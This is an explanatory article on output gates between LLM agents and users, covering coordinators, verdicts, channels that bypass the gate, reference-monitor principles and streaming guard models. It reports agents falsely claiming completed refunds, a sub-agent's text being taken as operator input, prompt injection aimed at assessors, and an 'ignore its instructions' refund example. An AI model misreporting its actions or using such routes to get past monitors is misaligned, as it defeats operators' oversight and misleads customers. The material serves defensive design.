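# Output gating between LLM agents and users: what a coordinator controls and where its filters fail

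## What an output gate is and the path a message takes through it

An output gate is a checkpoint between AI agents and their users. When an agent writes a message for a user, the gate holds it while an automated check or a human reviewer examines it. Depending on the result, the user gets the original message, a changed version or nothing. Developers also call this an output guardrail, output rail or pre-reply check.

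### Agents and coordinators

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write and interpret language. An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM pursues a task by choosing steps, writing messages and using ordinary software tools, such as a database query or a payment system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. Agents can handle more varied situations than workflows but are harder to predict.

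A common layout for multi-agent systems is hub and spoke, in which a central component splits up the task, hands the parts to specialised agents and collects their output. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends this layout when only one agent should have access to the user. *AstroGenesis* (2026), a system for astrophysical research, follows it strictly. Its specialised agents exchange nothing with each other or with the user, and a supervisor merges their results into a single reply.

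The coordinator is the central component that receives the agents' outputs and decides what happens to them. It may be an LLM agent, plain software, or a mixture of the two. The output gate is the part of the coordinator that every message is supposed to pass through before a user sees it, though whether every message does so is a separate problem. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and sets the gate's policy.

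### Why an operator might want a gate

Agents make false statements during ordinary office work. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models in a simulated company with imitations of products such as Salesforce and Zendesk. The models gave an answer in 2,304 runs and committed some violation in 918 of those, or 40%. The largest group of violations, with 290 runs, was false claims about an action or a record. Typically, the system refused a change and returned an error stating that nothing had changed, but the model told a customer or a colleague that the change had gone through. *MCAIR* (2026) calls this failure "agent completion unfaithfulness", meaning that the agent's final report claims success on a task the agent did not complete.

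The tasks were designed to provoke misconduct, so the 40% figure doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Results also varied a lot between models that look equally good overall. In 18 runs of refund and order tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 and GPT-6 Astra in none.

A false message can cost the operator money even if the agent does nothing except write it. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, concerned a passenger who booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had said that customers could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded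 $650.88 in damages. Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been an LLM, but the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on that. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay for invented chatbot answers that sound like policy.

### One message, from draft to log

Suppose a software subscription company runs its customer support with a coordinator and several agents, one of which handles billing. A customer writes that her card shows two charges for March. The coordinator passes the question to the billing agent, which checks the payment records and drafts a reply: "We charged you twice in March. A refund of $40 is due and will reach your card within five working days."

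The draft goes to the coordinator, which keeps it in a hold buffer until the gate has assessed it. Meanwhile, the customer sees at most a sign that a reply is on its way.

Next comes the assessor, which is whatever judges a message at the gate. It can be:

- a fixed rule
- a guard model, which is a model trained to label text as acceptable or not under a stated policy
- a general-purpose model with the policy in its instructions
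- a person

An operator can use several assessors at once. For the refund message, a rule might extract the dollar amount and look for a matching entry in the refund ledger, while a guard model checks the wording for promises that the policy forbids. Many assessors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold at or above which the gate acts. The operator also decides whether the assessor gets only the draft or also other information, such as the customer's question or the full record of the agent's tool calls.

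The assessment leads to a verdict, the gate's decision on the message. If the verdict is favourable, the coordinator delivers the text to the customer's chat window. Whatever the verdict, it logs the draft, the material the assessor had, the score, the verdict, the policy version in force and the text the customer received. If she later complains that her refund never came, the operator can use the log to reconstruct what happened.

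*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a working gate with much the same parts. A proxy between the agent and the user interface collects tool calls and their results while the agent works. It holds the final draft before delivery and passes the whole record to a guard model. The reply reaches the user only if the guard model judges it safe. A dashboard keeps the events, the judgement and how long the judgement took, so an operator can trace a blocked reply to its cause.

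### Four verdicts and two kinds of error

The gate can reach four verdicts:

- Release: the customer gets the draft as it stands.
- Revise: the text changes before it goes out. The coordinator may edit it, or send the objection back to the billing agent for a new draft. If the policy promises refunds within ten days, "five working days" has to go.
- Escalate: the draft goes to a human reviewer before any release, and waits in a review queue with the other escalated messages. An operator might require this for every refund above $500.
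- Withhold: the customer does not get the message, and may or may not learn that there was one. Suppression is another word for it.

Real systems use slightly different sets of decisions. The guardrail in *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval* (2026) can validate, transform or suppress a reply, but it can't send one to a human reviewer. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) uses four decisions: allow, reflect, confirm and block. "Reflect" gives the agent feedback without stopping it. "Confirm" pauses and asks the user for approval, which makes sense when an agent is about to delete the user's files. It would be useless for the refund message, because the customer would approve a message saying the company owes her $40.

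When several checks disagree, Kachuee and colleagues apply the most restrictive decision, so they don't need another model to arbitrate. Likewise, if the refund message satisfies the ledger rule but its guard-model score requires escalation, it goes to a reviewer.

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an acceptable message that the gate flags, such as a correct notice that a refund is due, which the customer then receives late or never. A false negative, or miss, is an unacceptable message that the gate lets through, such as a written promise of a refund the customer isn't owed. How often each occurs depends on the threshold and on the base rate, the share of all messages that are unacceptable.

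### What other controls can do that a gate cannot

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts technical safeguards by whether they apply during the model's development, while a system is running, or in the wider world after release. It suggests layering them because each has limits. An output gate is one layer, and four others are similar enough to be confused with it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes training the model to behave as a possible first layer of defence. Training affects everything the agent does, including steps that nobody inspects. If training has made the billing agent reliable about checking eligibility before it issues a refund, that check happens without delay, at a step that a gate doesn't influence. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a checker for agents' tool use, gives the argument for also having a gate: an external check needs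 no retraining and catches mistakes that the trained model still makes.

Filtering the user's input can stop the agent before it starts work. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender. A filter that catches the message stops the agent before it touches the payment system. An output gate acts only once there is a reply to check, and by then the agent may have already sent the money. The filter has this advantage only if the agent waits for it to finish. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the documentation for its agent-building software, also describes a parallel mode that saves time by letting the agent start while the filter is still running.

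An output gate can block the message "A refund of $40 is due", but tool approval controls whether the $40 is paid. In OpenAI's example, when a support agent decides to cancel an order, the software pauses the run with a pending approval and resumes it once someone approves or rejects the cancellation. An operator with only a gate can block the message after the payment has gone out, which leaves the customer with money and no explanation. OpenAI therefore advises developers who need checks around every tool call to put them next to the tool rather than rely on input or output checks alone.

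Reading logs afterwards adds no delay, but the customers have already received the messages. Someone who reads a month of billing conversations may notice that the agent offers refunds to anyone who mentions a lawyer, a pattern no single message would reveal. The reader can also check whether a payment followed each promise.

### The case for a gate, and the basic doubt

The gate's main advantage is its position. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes the output check as the last enforcement point before the user, able to block a reply even after an attack has influenced the agent. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a page on the airline's website. An assessor with access to that page would have had a fair chance of catching the contradiction before Moffatt bought a ticket.

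A gate also works without any change to the model, which matters most when the operator can't change it, as with a third-party agent that exposes only requests and replies. Kachuee and colleagues call such agents opaque and check them at that boundary. A gate is also fairly easy to install, because common agent frameworks provide a hook just before the reply. *AgentDoG 1.5* places its check there for that reason, and because one check per reply takes less time than one per tool call in a task with hundreds of calls.

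An output gate also gives the operator one place to set policy and keep records. If the refund limit changes, the operator edits the gate's policy once instead of changing the instructions of a dozen agents.

There is some evidence that this prevents harm. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, the larger of two guard models cut the unsafe replies that reached the user from 9 to 3 out of 16 on one benchmark, from 109 to 70 out of 260 on another, and from 33 to 15 out of 35 on a third. *MAS-Guard* reports larger reductions in successful attacks, 71.5% to 86.3%, but it also checks inputs, tool calls and traffic between agents, so those figures do not show the effect of the output check alone. The *AgentDoG 1.5* tests cover only cases in which the final reply itself could do the harm. The third benchmark was reduced to 35 cases because many of its original attacks did their damage earlier, through the agent's actions.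 In the first, a reply counts as unsafe if it reports the completion of a harmful financial action. Blocking that reply counts as a success, but it does not reverse a transfer the agent has already made.

The basic doubt about output gates is that they judge text, and the text may not show what matters. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated refund desk. The desk's procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund, but its payment tool will pay out without one, as a real tool would. Mohammadi copied correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as skipping the check. For four of the six fault types, the reply to the customer was character-for-character the same as in the correct run.

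A language model that received only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. That looks like partial success until one asks how often it flagged the same runs without the fault. Mohammadi's measure is the difference:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their fault-free originals flagged)

Δ was zero for all four types. The model flagged certain kinds of refund reply whether or not anything had gone wrong. A better model than this small, now old one would not help, because two runs with the same request and reply give the assessor the same input, and no assessor given only that input can tell them apart.

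When also given the agent's steps and an instruction to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 fault-free runs. It did badly at catching invented sentences in replies, which a gate would seem well placed to catch. Mohammadi had added one to each of 50 otherwise correct replies, for instance a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The model caught 9 of the 50, and 8 of those 9 contained the same sentence about a voucher. In most of the misses, the model discussed the reply in its written reasoning, and in 11 of them it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it.

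## Which messages pass through the gate and which do not

An output gate acts only on messages that the software routes through it. Suppose a billing agent handling a customer's double charge for March can send emails as well as chat replies. While the coordinator holds the agent's chat reply, the customer opens an email from the same agent promising her $400. The gate can still withhold the chat reply, but it can't recall the email. A better assessor wouldn't have helped, because the email was never sent to it for review.

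### Three conditions for a checkpoint

Computer security has had a standard for checkpoints since Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and anyone who could write programs for the machine might use them to reach secret data. Anderson recommends a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does the comparing has to meet three conditions:

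- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson then shows how an existing operating system, GCOS III, fails these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran without the memory check. The whole operating system couldn't serve as the checkpoint either, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Several teams had also broken through its protections in trial attacks.

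An output gate's task is less precisely defined than a reference monitor's, because the gate judges what a text means instead of looking up a permission. The three conditions for a reference monitor still apply, but LLM-based gates have trouble meeting each of them.

### Routes around the gate

A hub-and-spoke layout makes it easier to invoke the gate every time. In *AstroGenesis*, the specialist agents report only to a supervisor, so every final answer leaves through one point, and a gate there would cover them all. If a specialist returns control without a conclusive result, the supervisor ends the task with its own closing message, which keeps unfinished internal output from reaching the researcher.

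The gate would not cover everything the researcher reads, because the system also streams progress updates and intermediate results to the chat interface by a separate route while the agents work. Astronomers have good reason to want these updates, since a long analysis is easier to trust if they can follow it.

A customer-support system can easily have more. The table assumes a gate that checks only the final chat reply.

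| Channel to the customer | Example | Does the gate cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final chat reply | "A refund of $40 is due" | Yes |
| Progress updates | "Issuing your refund" appears while the agent works | Only if the gate also holds the stream |
| Email and notifications | The agent's email tool sends a receipt | No |
| Files and shared documents | The agent saves a corrected invoice in her account | No, even if the reply links to it |
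| Tool calls with visible effects | $40 arrives on her card, or her subscription ends | No |
| Stored conversations | She reopens the chat and finds a rejected draft | No |

An operator can send all of these channels through the same gate or give each its own check. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a long-running agent system with separate checks for email. The email agent can write only to addresses on a fixed list, and the system's scoring gate can't override that list. Fixed rules also block emails that contain credentials or details of the system's internals.

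Installing a framework's guardrail does not guarantee that every reply is checked. In OpenAI's agent software, an output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output. If a triage agent hands a conversation to a billing agent, which writes the reply, a guardrail attached only to the triage agent never runs. When a guardrail rejects a reply, the JavaScript version throws an error, and the developer's own code must determine what the customer receives. In Agno, another framework, the example in the *Output Guardrail* documentation checks the answer before displaying it, but does not retract text that has already streamed to the user or erase rejected text from stored runs.

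*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much a check on final outputs can miss. The researchers gave teams of agents 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. Each task came with private data and a list of the items the agents needed, and any other item that appeared in a channel counted as a leak. Final outputs leaked data in 27.2% of runs, and messages between agents did in 68.8%. In a healthcare workflow that the researchers audited, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, after sending another agent the patient's complete medical record.

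An output-only audit would pass about 61% of the leaking runs as clean. Of all runs, 68.9% had a leak in at least one measured channel, and 27.2% had a leak in the final output. The abstract gives the difference, 41.7%, as the violations that such an audit misses. This understates the result because it is a share of all runs, not of the runs that leaked (41.7/68.9, or about 61%).

Many of those leaks never reached a user, and the study's strict definition counts even oversharing among a company's own agents. The large-scale results also leave out files and logs, which a user might open. Teams with a coordinator did better on final outputs than a single agent doing the same work, which leaked in 43.2% of them.

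An operator can put a single checkpoint at the edge of the virtual machine in which the agent runs, rather than guard each channel separately. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, do this for coding agents. At that edge, tool calls and agent-written scripts both appear as file operations or network requests, so a new tool doesn't open a new route. They point out that a checkpoint inside the agent framework covers only the tools that the developer declared, which makes complete coverage "an assumption about the deployment". Their monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. It doesn't check the agent's text replies to the user, because they leave harm from text alone out of scope. An output gate does roughly the reverse, checking replies but not actions, so an operator worried about both false refund notices and real refunds would need the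 monitor as well as the gate.

### When an agent's text passes for the operator's

Anderson's reference monitor depends on the system correctly identifying every user. Similarly, a coordinator must be able to tell the operator's instructions from text that an agent wrote, which Springdrift failed to do in March 2026.

In Springdrift, a central loop takes input from the operator, hands work to sub-agents and delivers the replies. Sub-agents had a tool for asking a human questions, but it put their prompts in the central loop's input channel, where they looked like something the operator had typed. A sub-agent could therefore steer the whole system with the operator's authority. The monitoring data didn't show this because the responses also came back as normal user input. On 21 March the main agent noticed odd patterns in the conversation and described the fault.

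The main agent had concluded that the problem lay in its own judgement, not in the structure, but Brady fixed it by replacing the tool with structured return values. A sub-agent now returns its result as the answer to the call that started it, with labelled fields for details such as sources or the files it changed. The loop receives this as an agent's result, so it can't be mistaken for something the operator typed.

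An output gate would not have stopped this, because the fault was on the input side. The fault could also have weakened other checks. The published design examines the operator's typed input less strictly than email or scheduled jobs, because an operator may have good reason to discuss the safety system itself. Text mistaken for the operator's gets the same leniency. Brady chose the episode as an illustration from a 23-day trial with one operator, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

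### Tampering through the message itself

Access controls can protect a gate from direct tampering. In *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, an agent may request an action but may not change the policy or issue an approval. The design also requires protecting the path between the monitor and the tools, because the monitor can't block calls that someone has rerouted around it.

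An LLM assessor can also be manipulated by the messages it reads. An attacker could plant an instruction in a web page, the agent could copy it into a draft, and the assessor might follow it. Hempel and colleagues expect attackers to try this on the language model in their system, so they limit what the model can do. A written policy settles most cases, and the model decides only the rest. It can never release anything that a rule has refused.

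On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks with planted instructions, this arrangement cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks. When the team refused everything that the policy didn't clearly allow, completion fell to 42.7%, so the fallible model's decisions let the agent complete about twice as many tasks. On another benchmark, an attacker that kept rewriting its instructions succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% with no defence.

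These figures measure the quality of the decisions but provide little evidence about coverage, because the benchmarks simulate their tools and have no machine boundary to guard. The team also ran the tests without any refusal rules, to avoid tailoring the policy to known attacks. The tests therefore did not exercise the design's limit on the model's authority.

### Too large to verify

Nobody can analyse an LLM completely, and testers can try only a tiny share of the messages it might have to evaluate. Anderson considered trial attacks weak evidence of security, because if they fail, the owner learns only that the state of the system is unknown. The same is true of a guard model that withstands a round of test attacks.

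According to *Tether* (2026), many agent products use a second LLM to review commands before they run. *Tether* itself uses a policy engine with machine-checked proofs. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) uses no model to make the decision. Its check runs on every tool call and computes the decision from a single string.

Both of these check actions, and a short rule is often enough for that. A short rule can also confirm that the $40 in a message matches the refund ledger, but it is much harder to write one that recognises when a friendly paragraph promises something the company won't honour. Proofs also don't make up for bad inputs or gaps in the policy. In an example from *Agenra*, an attacker has corrupted the directory, so the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule and gets the wrong address.

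It is probably sensible to split the gate in two. A small piece of ordinary software, the monitor, holds every message and releases it only on a favourable verdict, while a large, fallible model supplies the verdicts. Hempel and colleagues divide their system this way. They can guarantee that every file change or network request goes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before release, and that a refused one never gets out. Those guarantees hold however badly the model judges, provided the monitor is sound and the agent has no other channels. If the model crashes or returns something unreadable, the monitor treats that as a refusal. The operator of an output gate with this structure could establish whether any chat reply skipped it, but would still have to measure how often the verdicts are right.

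### A coordinator that also plans and writes

The split is harder to maintain when the coordinator does more than judge. The supervisor in *AstroGenesis* chooses which agents to run, checks their results for completeness and consistency, and writes the final answer that the researcher reads. It answers simple questions itself. For complex requests, a separate planner breaks the work into steps and a replanner confirms that the agents have finished them, but the results still go back to the supervisor.

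So the supervisor both checks the specialists' work and writes the result. If a coordinator like this ran the refund desk and left the eligibility check out of its plan, it might well leave out the same check when reviewing the reply. A coordinator that only judges would at least review the reply under separate instructions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) recommends specifying who decides what separately from the agents' own logic. An operator who does that can see from the specification whether the planner and the judge are the same component.

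Reid and colleagues warn more broadly that a central orchestrator may split tasks inconsistently, pick the wrong specialist or do worse as the work gets more complex. These weaknesses can become bottlenecks for the whole system, because the specialists generally don't see the full task and so can't correct them. Moving the judging to a separate model would help, though less if the two models are similar, since Reid and colleagues also warn that agents built on similar models tend to be vulnerable to the same inputs.

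Even a coordinator that only judges replies is a single point of failure. On 5 April 2026, a bug miscalibrated Springdrift's output gate, which then rejected every reply, including one-word acknowledgements, until the operator fixed it. A bug that made the gate approve everything would have been harder to notice, because the replies would have seemed to have no problems.

### What a message protocol can guarantee

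An operator can also fix the permitted routes in advance and prove that the software follows them. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, adapt a standard notation for communication protocols. In a message sequence chart each participant has a vertical line, and each message is an arrow from one line to another. The developer writes a single workflow for the whole system, and a tool called ZipperGen derives a separate program for each participant. With variable declarations left out, the refund reply might look like this in their notation:

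```
act Billing : draft = write_reply(question)
msg Billing(draft) -> Gate(draft)
act Gate : ok = assess(draft)
if ok@Gate then {
  msg Gate(draft) -> Customer(reply)
} else {
  msg Gate(draft) -> Reviewer(draft)
}
```

The label `ok@Gate` means that the gate alone chooses the branch. No line sends anything from Billing to Customer, so the program derived for the billing agent contains no such message, and the customer can receive the draft only after `assess` has run. ZipperGen also adds control messages that carry the gate's choice to the other participants. Without them, the customer's program might wait forever for a reply that had gone to the reviewer.

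Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs never deadlock, meaning participants never get stuck waiting for each other. The programs also preserve the order of steps in the workflow, such as human approval before an external action. The proof checker Lean has verified all their results.

The paper's guarantees apply to the workflow as written, which may be poorly designed. In the introductory example, a planner decides whether its plan needs human review. If it does, the reviewer and the agent that carries out the plan can work at the same time. The critique arrives before the final summary, but perhaps after the plan has been carried out, so the review doesn't block anything. An LLM can also generate the workflow while the system is running, and the result will still be free of deadlock, but it may not include a gate.

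The proofs also don't cover what happens inside each step. They treat `write_reply` and `assess` as closed boxes with typed inputs and outputs. If `write_reply` calls an email tool, it can reach the customer through a channel that isn't in the chart. If `assess` approves a false statement, such as a promise of $400 instead of $40, the reply still satisfies the protocol and the software delivers it in the right order to the right person, because a type can require the draft to be text but can't require it to be true. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that agents exchange messages in ordinary language, whose meaning can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step.

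## Holding a message: checking whole responses, sentences or tokens

The operator also has to decide when the gate checks each reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and people expect chat software to display the text as it is written. At 20 tokens per second, a 160-token reply takes eight seconds. If the gate holds the reply until it is complete, it can check the whole text, but the user has nothing to read for those eight seconds. Releasing the reply in pieces shortens the wait, but the gate then has to check each piece before the rest is written.

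The operator can choose between checking whole responses, sentences or tokens only if the agent's text arrives as a stream. In the refund example, the billing agent hands the coordinator a finished draft, so the gate may as well check the whole draft. Many systems stream the final agent's text straight to the chat window, and in those systems the timing of the check matters a lot.

### What the customer may have read already

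The assessor can check the whole response, each sentence or each token.

| Unit checked | What the assessor has | What the customer may have read before the gate acts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | The complete text | Nothing if the gate holds the text, everything if it doesn't |
| Each sentence | The reply so far, ending at a natural break | The earlier sentences |
| Each token | The reply so far, often ending mid-phrase | Everything up to the token that triggered the stop |

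Suppose the billing agent writes "We charged you twice in March. A refund of $400 is due" when the ledger shows a refund of $40. If the gate holds the whole reply, the customer sees neither sentence. If it checks each sentence, she reads the first one, which is true, and then the reply stops. If it checks each token and the model writes numbers one digit at a time, as some do, the assessor may have no reason to object until the last zero, because "$40" matches the ledger.

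How often the gate checks text and whether it holds the text during the check are separate decisions. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, described two modes in October 2024. By default, the service collects text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. In the asynchronous mode, the service sends text immediately while the filter is still checking it, and Microsoft guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. The refund notice is about 100 characters long, so the customer could have read all of it before the warning came.

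Amazon's cloud service offers the same two modes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* adds that the asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, presumably because the text has already gone out. An asynchronous filter can stop a bad reply only after the user has received the start of it.

### A hold buffer that runs one sentence behind

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, designed a gate that holds text without making the user wait for the whole reply. It works like this:

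1. The agent's model writes tokens into a hold buffer that the user can't see.
2. When a punctuation mark completes a chunk, a guard model receives the user's question and the whole reply up to that point.
3. While the guard model works, the agent's model writes the next chunk into the buffer.
4. If the guard model passes the text, the user sees the chunk. If not, the gate stops the reply or revises it, and the chunk stays hidden.

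The display therefore runs about one chunk behind the writing. The release rule for chunk *i* is:

d_i = 1 if P(unsafe | question, chunks 1 to i) ≥ η, otherwise 0

Here η is the threshold. A result of 0 releases the chunk and a result of 1 blocks it. In practice, the guard model outputs one of three labels ("safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe"), and in the main tests "uncertain" also blocks the chunk.

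The guard model rereads the reply from the beginning each time, so it can catch a sentence that is harmful only in combination with an earlier one. By then the earlier sentence is already on the user's screen, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the gate can't withdraw it.

The chunks can be shorter than a sentence because the splitting software cuts at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, including those in decimals and abbreviations. A gate that copied it would split "$1,250" into "$1," and "250", and a ledger rule that ran after the first chunk would check a refund of $1 instead of $1,250. An operator whose messages contain sums of money would need a better splitter, which isn't hard to write.

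### How much delay each method adds

Yu and colleagues compare three ways of running the same guard model. Let N be the number of tokens in the reply, M the number of chunks, v the writing speed in tokens per second and D the time one check takes. Writing the reply takes T_dec = N/v. The total time is then:

- Check once at the end: T_dec + D
- Stop writing at every chunk until its check finishes: T_dec + M·D
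- Check each chunk while the model writes the next: T_dec + (M − 1)·Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

The term (N/M)/v is the time to write an average chunk, so Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next chunk. If the check finishes first, Δ is zero. The last check always adds its full time because no text is left to write while it runs.

In the tests, the average reply had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds (ms). Checking once at the end adds 36 ms, while stopping to check every chunk adds 16 × 36 = 576 ms. The delay from the parallel method depends on how fast the model writes. At 160 tokens per second or slower, a ten-token chunk takes at least 62.5 ms to write, which is longer than the check, so the method adds only the final 36 ms.

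At 320 tokens per second, a chunk takes 31.25 ms. Δ is then 4.75 ms, and the formula gives 15 × 4.75 + 36, or about 107 ms. Yu and colleagues report 102.5 ms, which is the result for 14 overruns instead of 15. The difference is too small to matter to a user.

These totals don't show the main benefit of the parallel method, which is that the user can start reading sooner. At 20 tokens per second, a single check at the end shows the user nothing until about 8.04 seconds. The parallel method finishes at the same time but shows the first chunk after about 0.54 seconds.

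The benefit depends on a fast assessor. With ten-token chunks, a 36 ms check keeps up with any model that writes fewer than about 278 tokens per second. Suppose the operator replaces the guard model with a large general-purpose model that takes two seconds per check, and the agent writes a 160-token reply at 40 tokens per second. Writing the reply takes four seconds, so a single check at the end delivers it after six. Checking every chunk as the agent writes would take about 32 seconds, because the sixteen checks would run one after another. That operator would do better to check once at the end or in a few large pieces.

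The figures come from replaying stored replies with average timings, and timings in a live service would vary more. A chunk like "Yes," takes almost no time to generate, and checks slow down when many customers send messages at once. An operator would want to measure the slowest checks as well as the average.

### How early guard models catch unsafe text

Yu and colleagues ran eight models on five test sets, revealing each response one chunk at a time. They counted a safe response as a false positive if the model flagged it at any point. The table gives averages over the five sets, with the lowest and highest false-positive rates in the last column.

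| Model | Unsafe responses flagged within two sentences | Safe responses flagged at some point | Range across test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% | 4.5–15.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1% | 22.3% | 5.7–45.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 77.9% | 18.5% | 5.2–45.4% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 73.7% | 22.9% | 9.9–59.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% | 3.8–15.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% | 7.4–29.3% |
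| LlamaGuard4-12B | 58.1% | 11.5% | 4.4–27.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 53.6% | 9.0% | 4.9–13.4% |

SentGuard does best on both measures (its exact false-positive average is 7.41%), but its own team made one of the five sets, StreamSafe, and SentGuard was trained on part of that set. Without StreamSafe, SentGuard's averages barely change, at 90.7% and 8.1%, while WildGuard's improve to 84.7% and 16.6%. SentGuard still leads, but by less than in the table.

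The last column gives reason for caution when choosing a guard model from published results. LlamaGuard3-8B flagged 9.86% of the safe responses in BeaverTails and 59.41% of those in StreamSafe, which includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A model may well discuss a dangerous request before refusing it, and that discussion can look like the start of a harmful answer. An operator who tested LlamaGuard3-8B on BeaverTails and then used it on an agent that displays its reasoning could get six times as many false alarms as expected.

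Even when a filter detects an unsafe response within two sentences, the user may already have read part of it. On BeaverTails, SentGuard flagged 76.3% of unsafe responses at the first chunk and 83.5% by the second. For the roughly 7% flagged only at the second chunk, the user would already have read the first.

StreamSafe's eight categories of unsafe content include violence, self-harm, sexual content and copyright violation, but none covers a false statement about a refund. The results are therefore poor evidence of how well any of these models would check a billing agent's messages, though they are good evidence about the effects of timing.

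### Why unfinished text causes false alarms

LlamaGuard3-8B judges StreamSafe's responses much better when it gets them whole, with an F1 score of 91.8 out of 100. Misses and false positives both lower F1. The test set has 683 safe and 517 unsafe responses, so a model with that score can't have flagged more than about 14% of the safe ones. Most of the 59% must therefore come from judging the same responses before they were complete.

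Part of the explanation is simply that the model has more chances to be wrong. If each check wrongly flags a safe text with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in M checks is:

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, sixteen checks give at least one false alarm 15% of the time, and 160 checks, one per token, give at least one 80% of the time. The actual increase is smaller because each check covers most of the same text as the one before, so the errors are far from independent.

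Unfinished text can also mean something different from the finished text. "We will refund the whole year," looks like a forbidden promise until "if you cancel before 1 April" arrives. A splitter that cuts at commas would send the first part to the assessor on its own.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured the combined effect by training a model with 7 billion parameters to classify complete responses. The model correctly passed 93.29% of benign responses when it received them whole, but only 63.18% when it judged them token by token as the text grew, even with a tuned stopping rule that required about ten high-scoring tokens to flag a response. A smaller version with 0.5 billion parameters lost much less, falling from 96.80% to 87.57%.

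### Waiting for several flags

Training on unfinished text did help. Li and colleagues built a streaming content monitor, which gives each new token a harm score and stops the reply once *k* tokens have reached the threshold. They trained it on 29,000 prompts and responses with a label on every word. The labels are crude, because all the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a harmful sentence count as harmful. During training, a second scorer judges the complete response, and the method pushes the token scores to agree with it. This helps the monitor predict, to some extent, whether the full reply will be harmful. The second scorer isn't needed after training.

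The 7-billion-parameter monitor passed 97.72% of benign responses and caught 97.19% of harmful ones. The ordinary model caught slightly more of the harmful ones, 98.44%, but raised many false alarms. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a response's tokens. Yu and colleagues also found that training on partial responses raised the share of unsafe responses that SentGuard flagged at the first sentence from 53.87% to 83.45% on one test set.

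The operator can adjust *k*. As Li and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, the share of stopped responses that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful responses the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small *k* for children's services and a larger one for customer support, where false alarms annoy people.

A billing agent could start a reply with an accurate sentence and wrongly promise $400 in the next. The amount may be the only wrong token, so a monitor that needs four flags to stop a reply, as this one did in the main tests, might never stop it. Requiring more flags (a larger *k*) therefore suits customer support only if the danger is offensive or harmful language, which tends to run over many words.

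### Forecasting harm

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a guard model called StreamGuard to score an unfinished reply by how harmful the finished one would be, averaged over likely continuations. An opening that introduces the first step of building a bomb should score high even before it gives any instructions, because most continuations would supply them. If the reply so far is only "The", it should score low, even if it later becomes harmful.

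To produce the training targets, the researchers had four language models each write four continuations of every unfinished reply. An existing guard model scored the sixteen continuations from 0 to 1, and the average became the target. If twelve continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. In use, StreamGuard predicts this average directly from the text so far, without generating any continuations.

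Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained to find the point where a reply becomes unsafe. On 813 unsafe responses, the largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% on time and missed 4.9%, while Qwen3Guard-Stream's strict setting flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of a set of safe responses that resemble unsafe ones. A response counted as unsafe only after a model flagged two tokens in a row, which filters out momentary errors.

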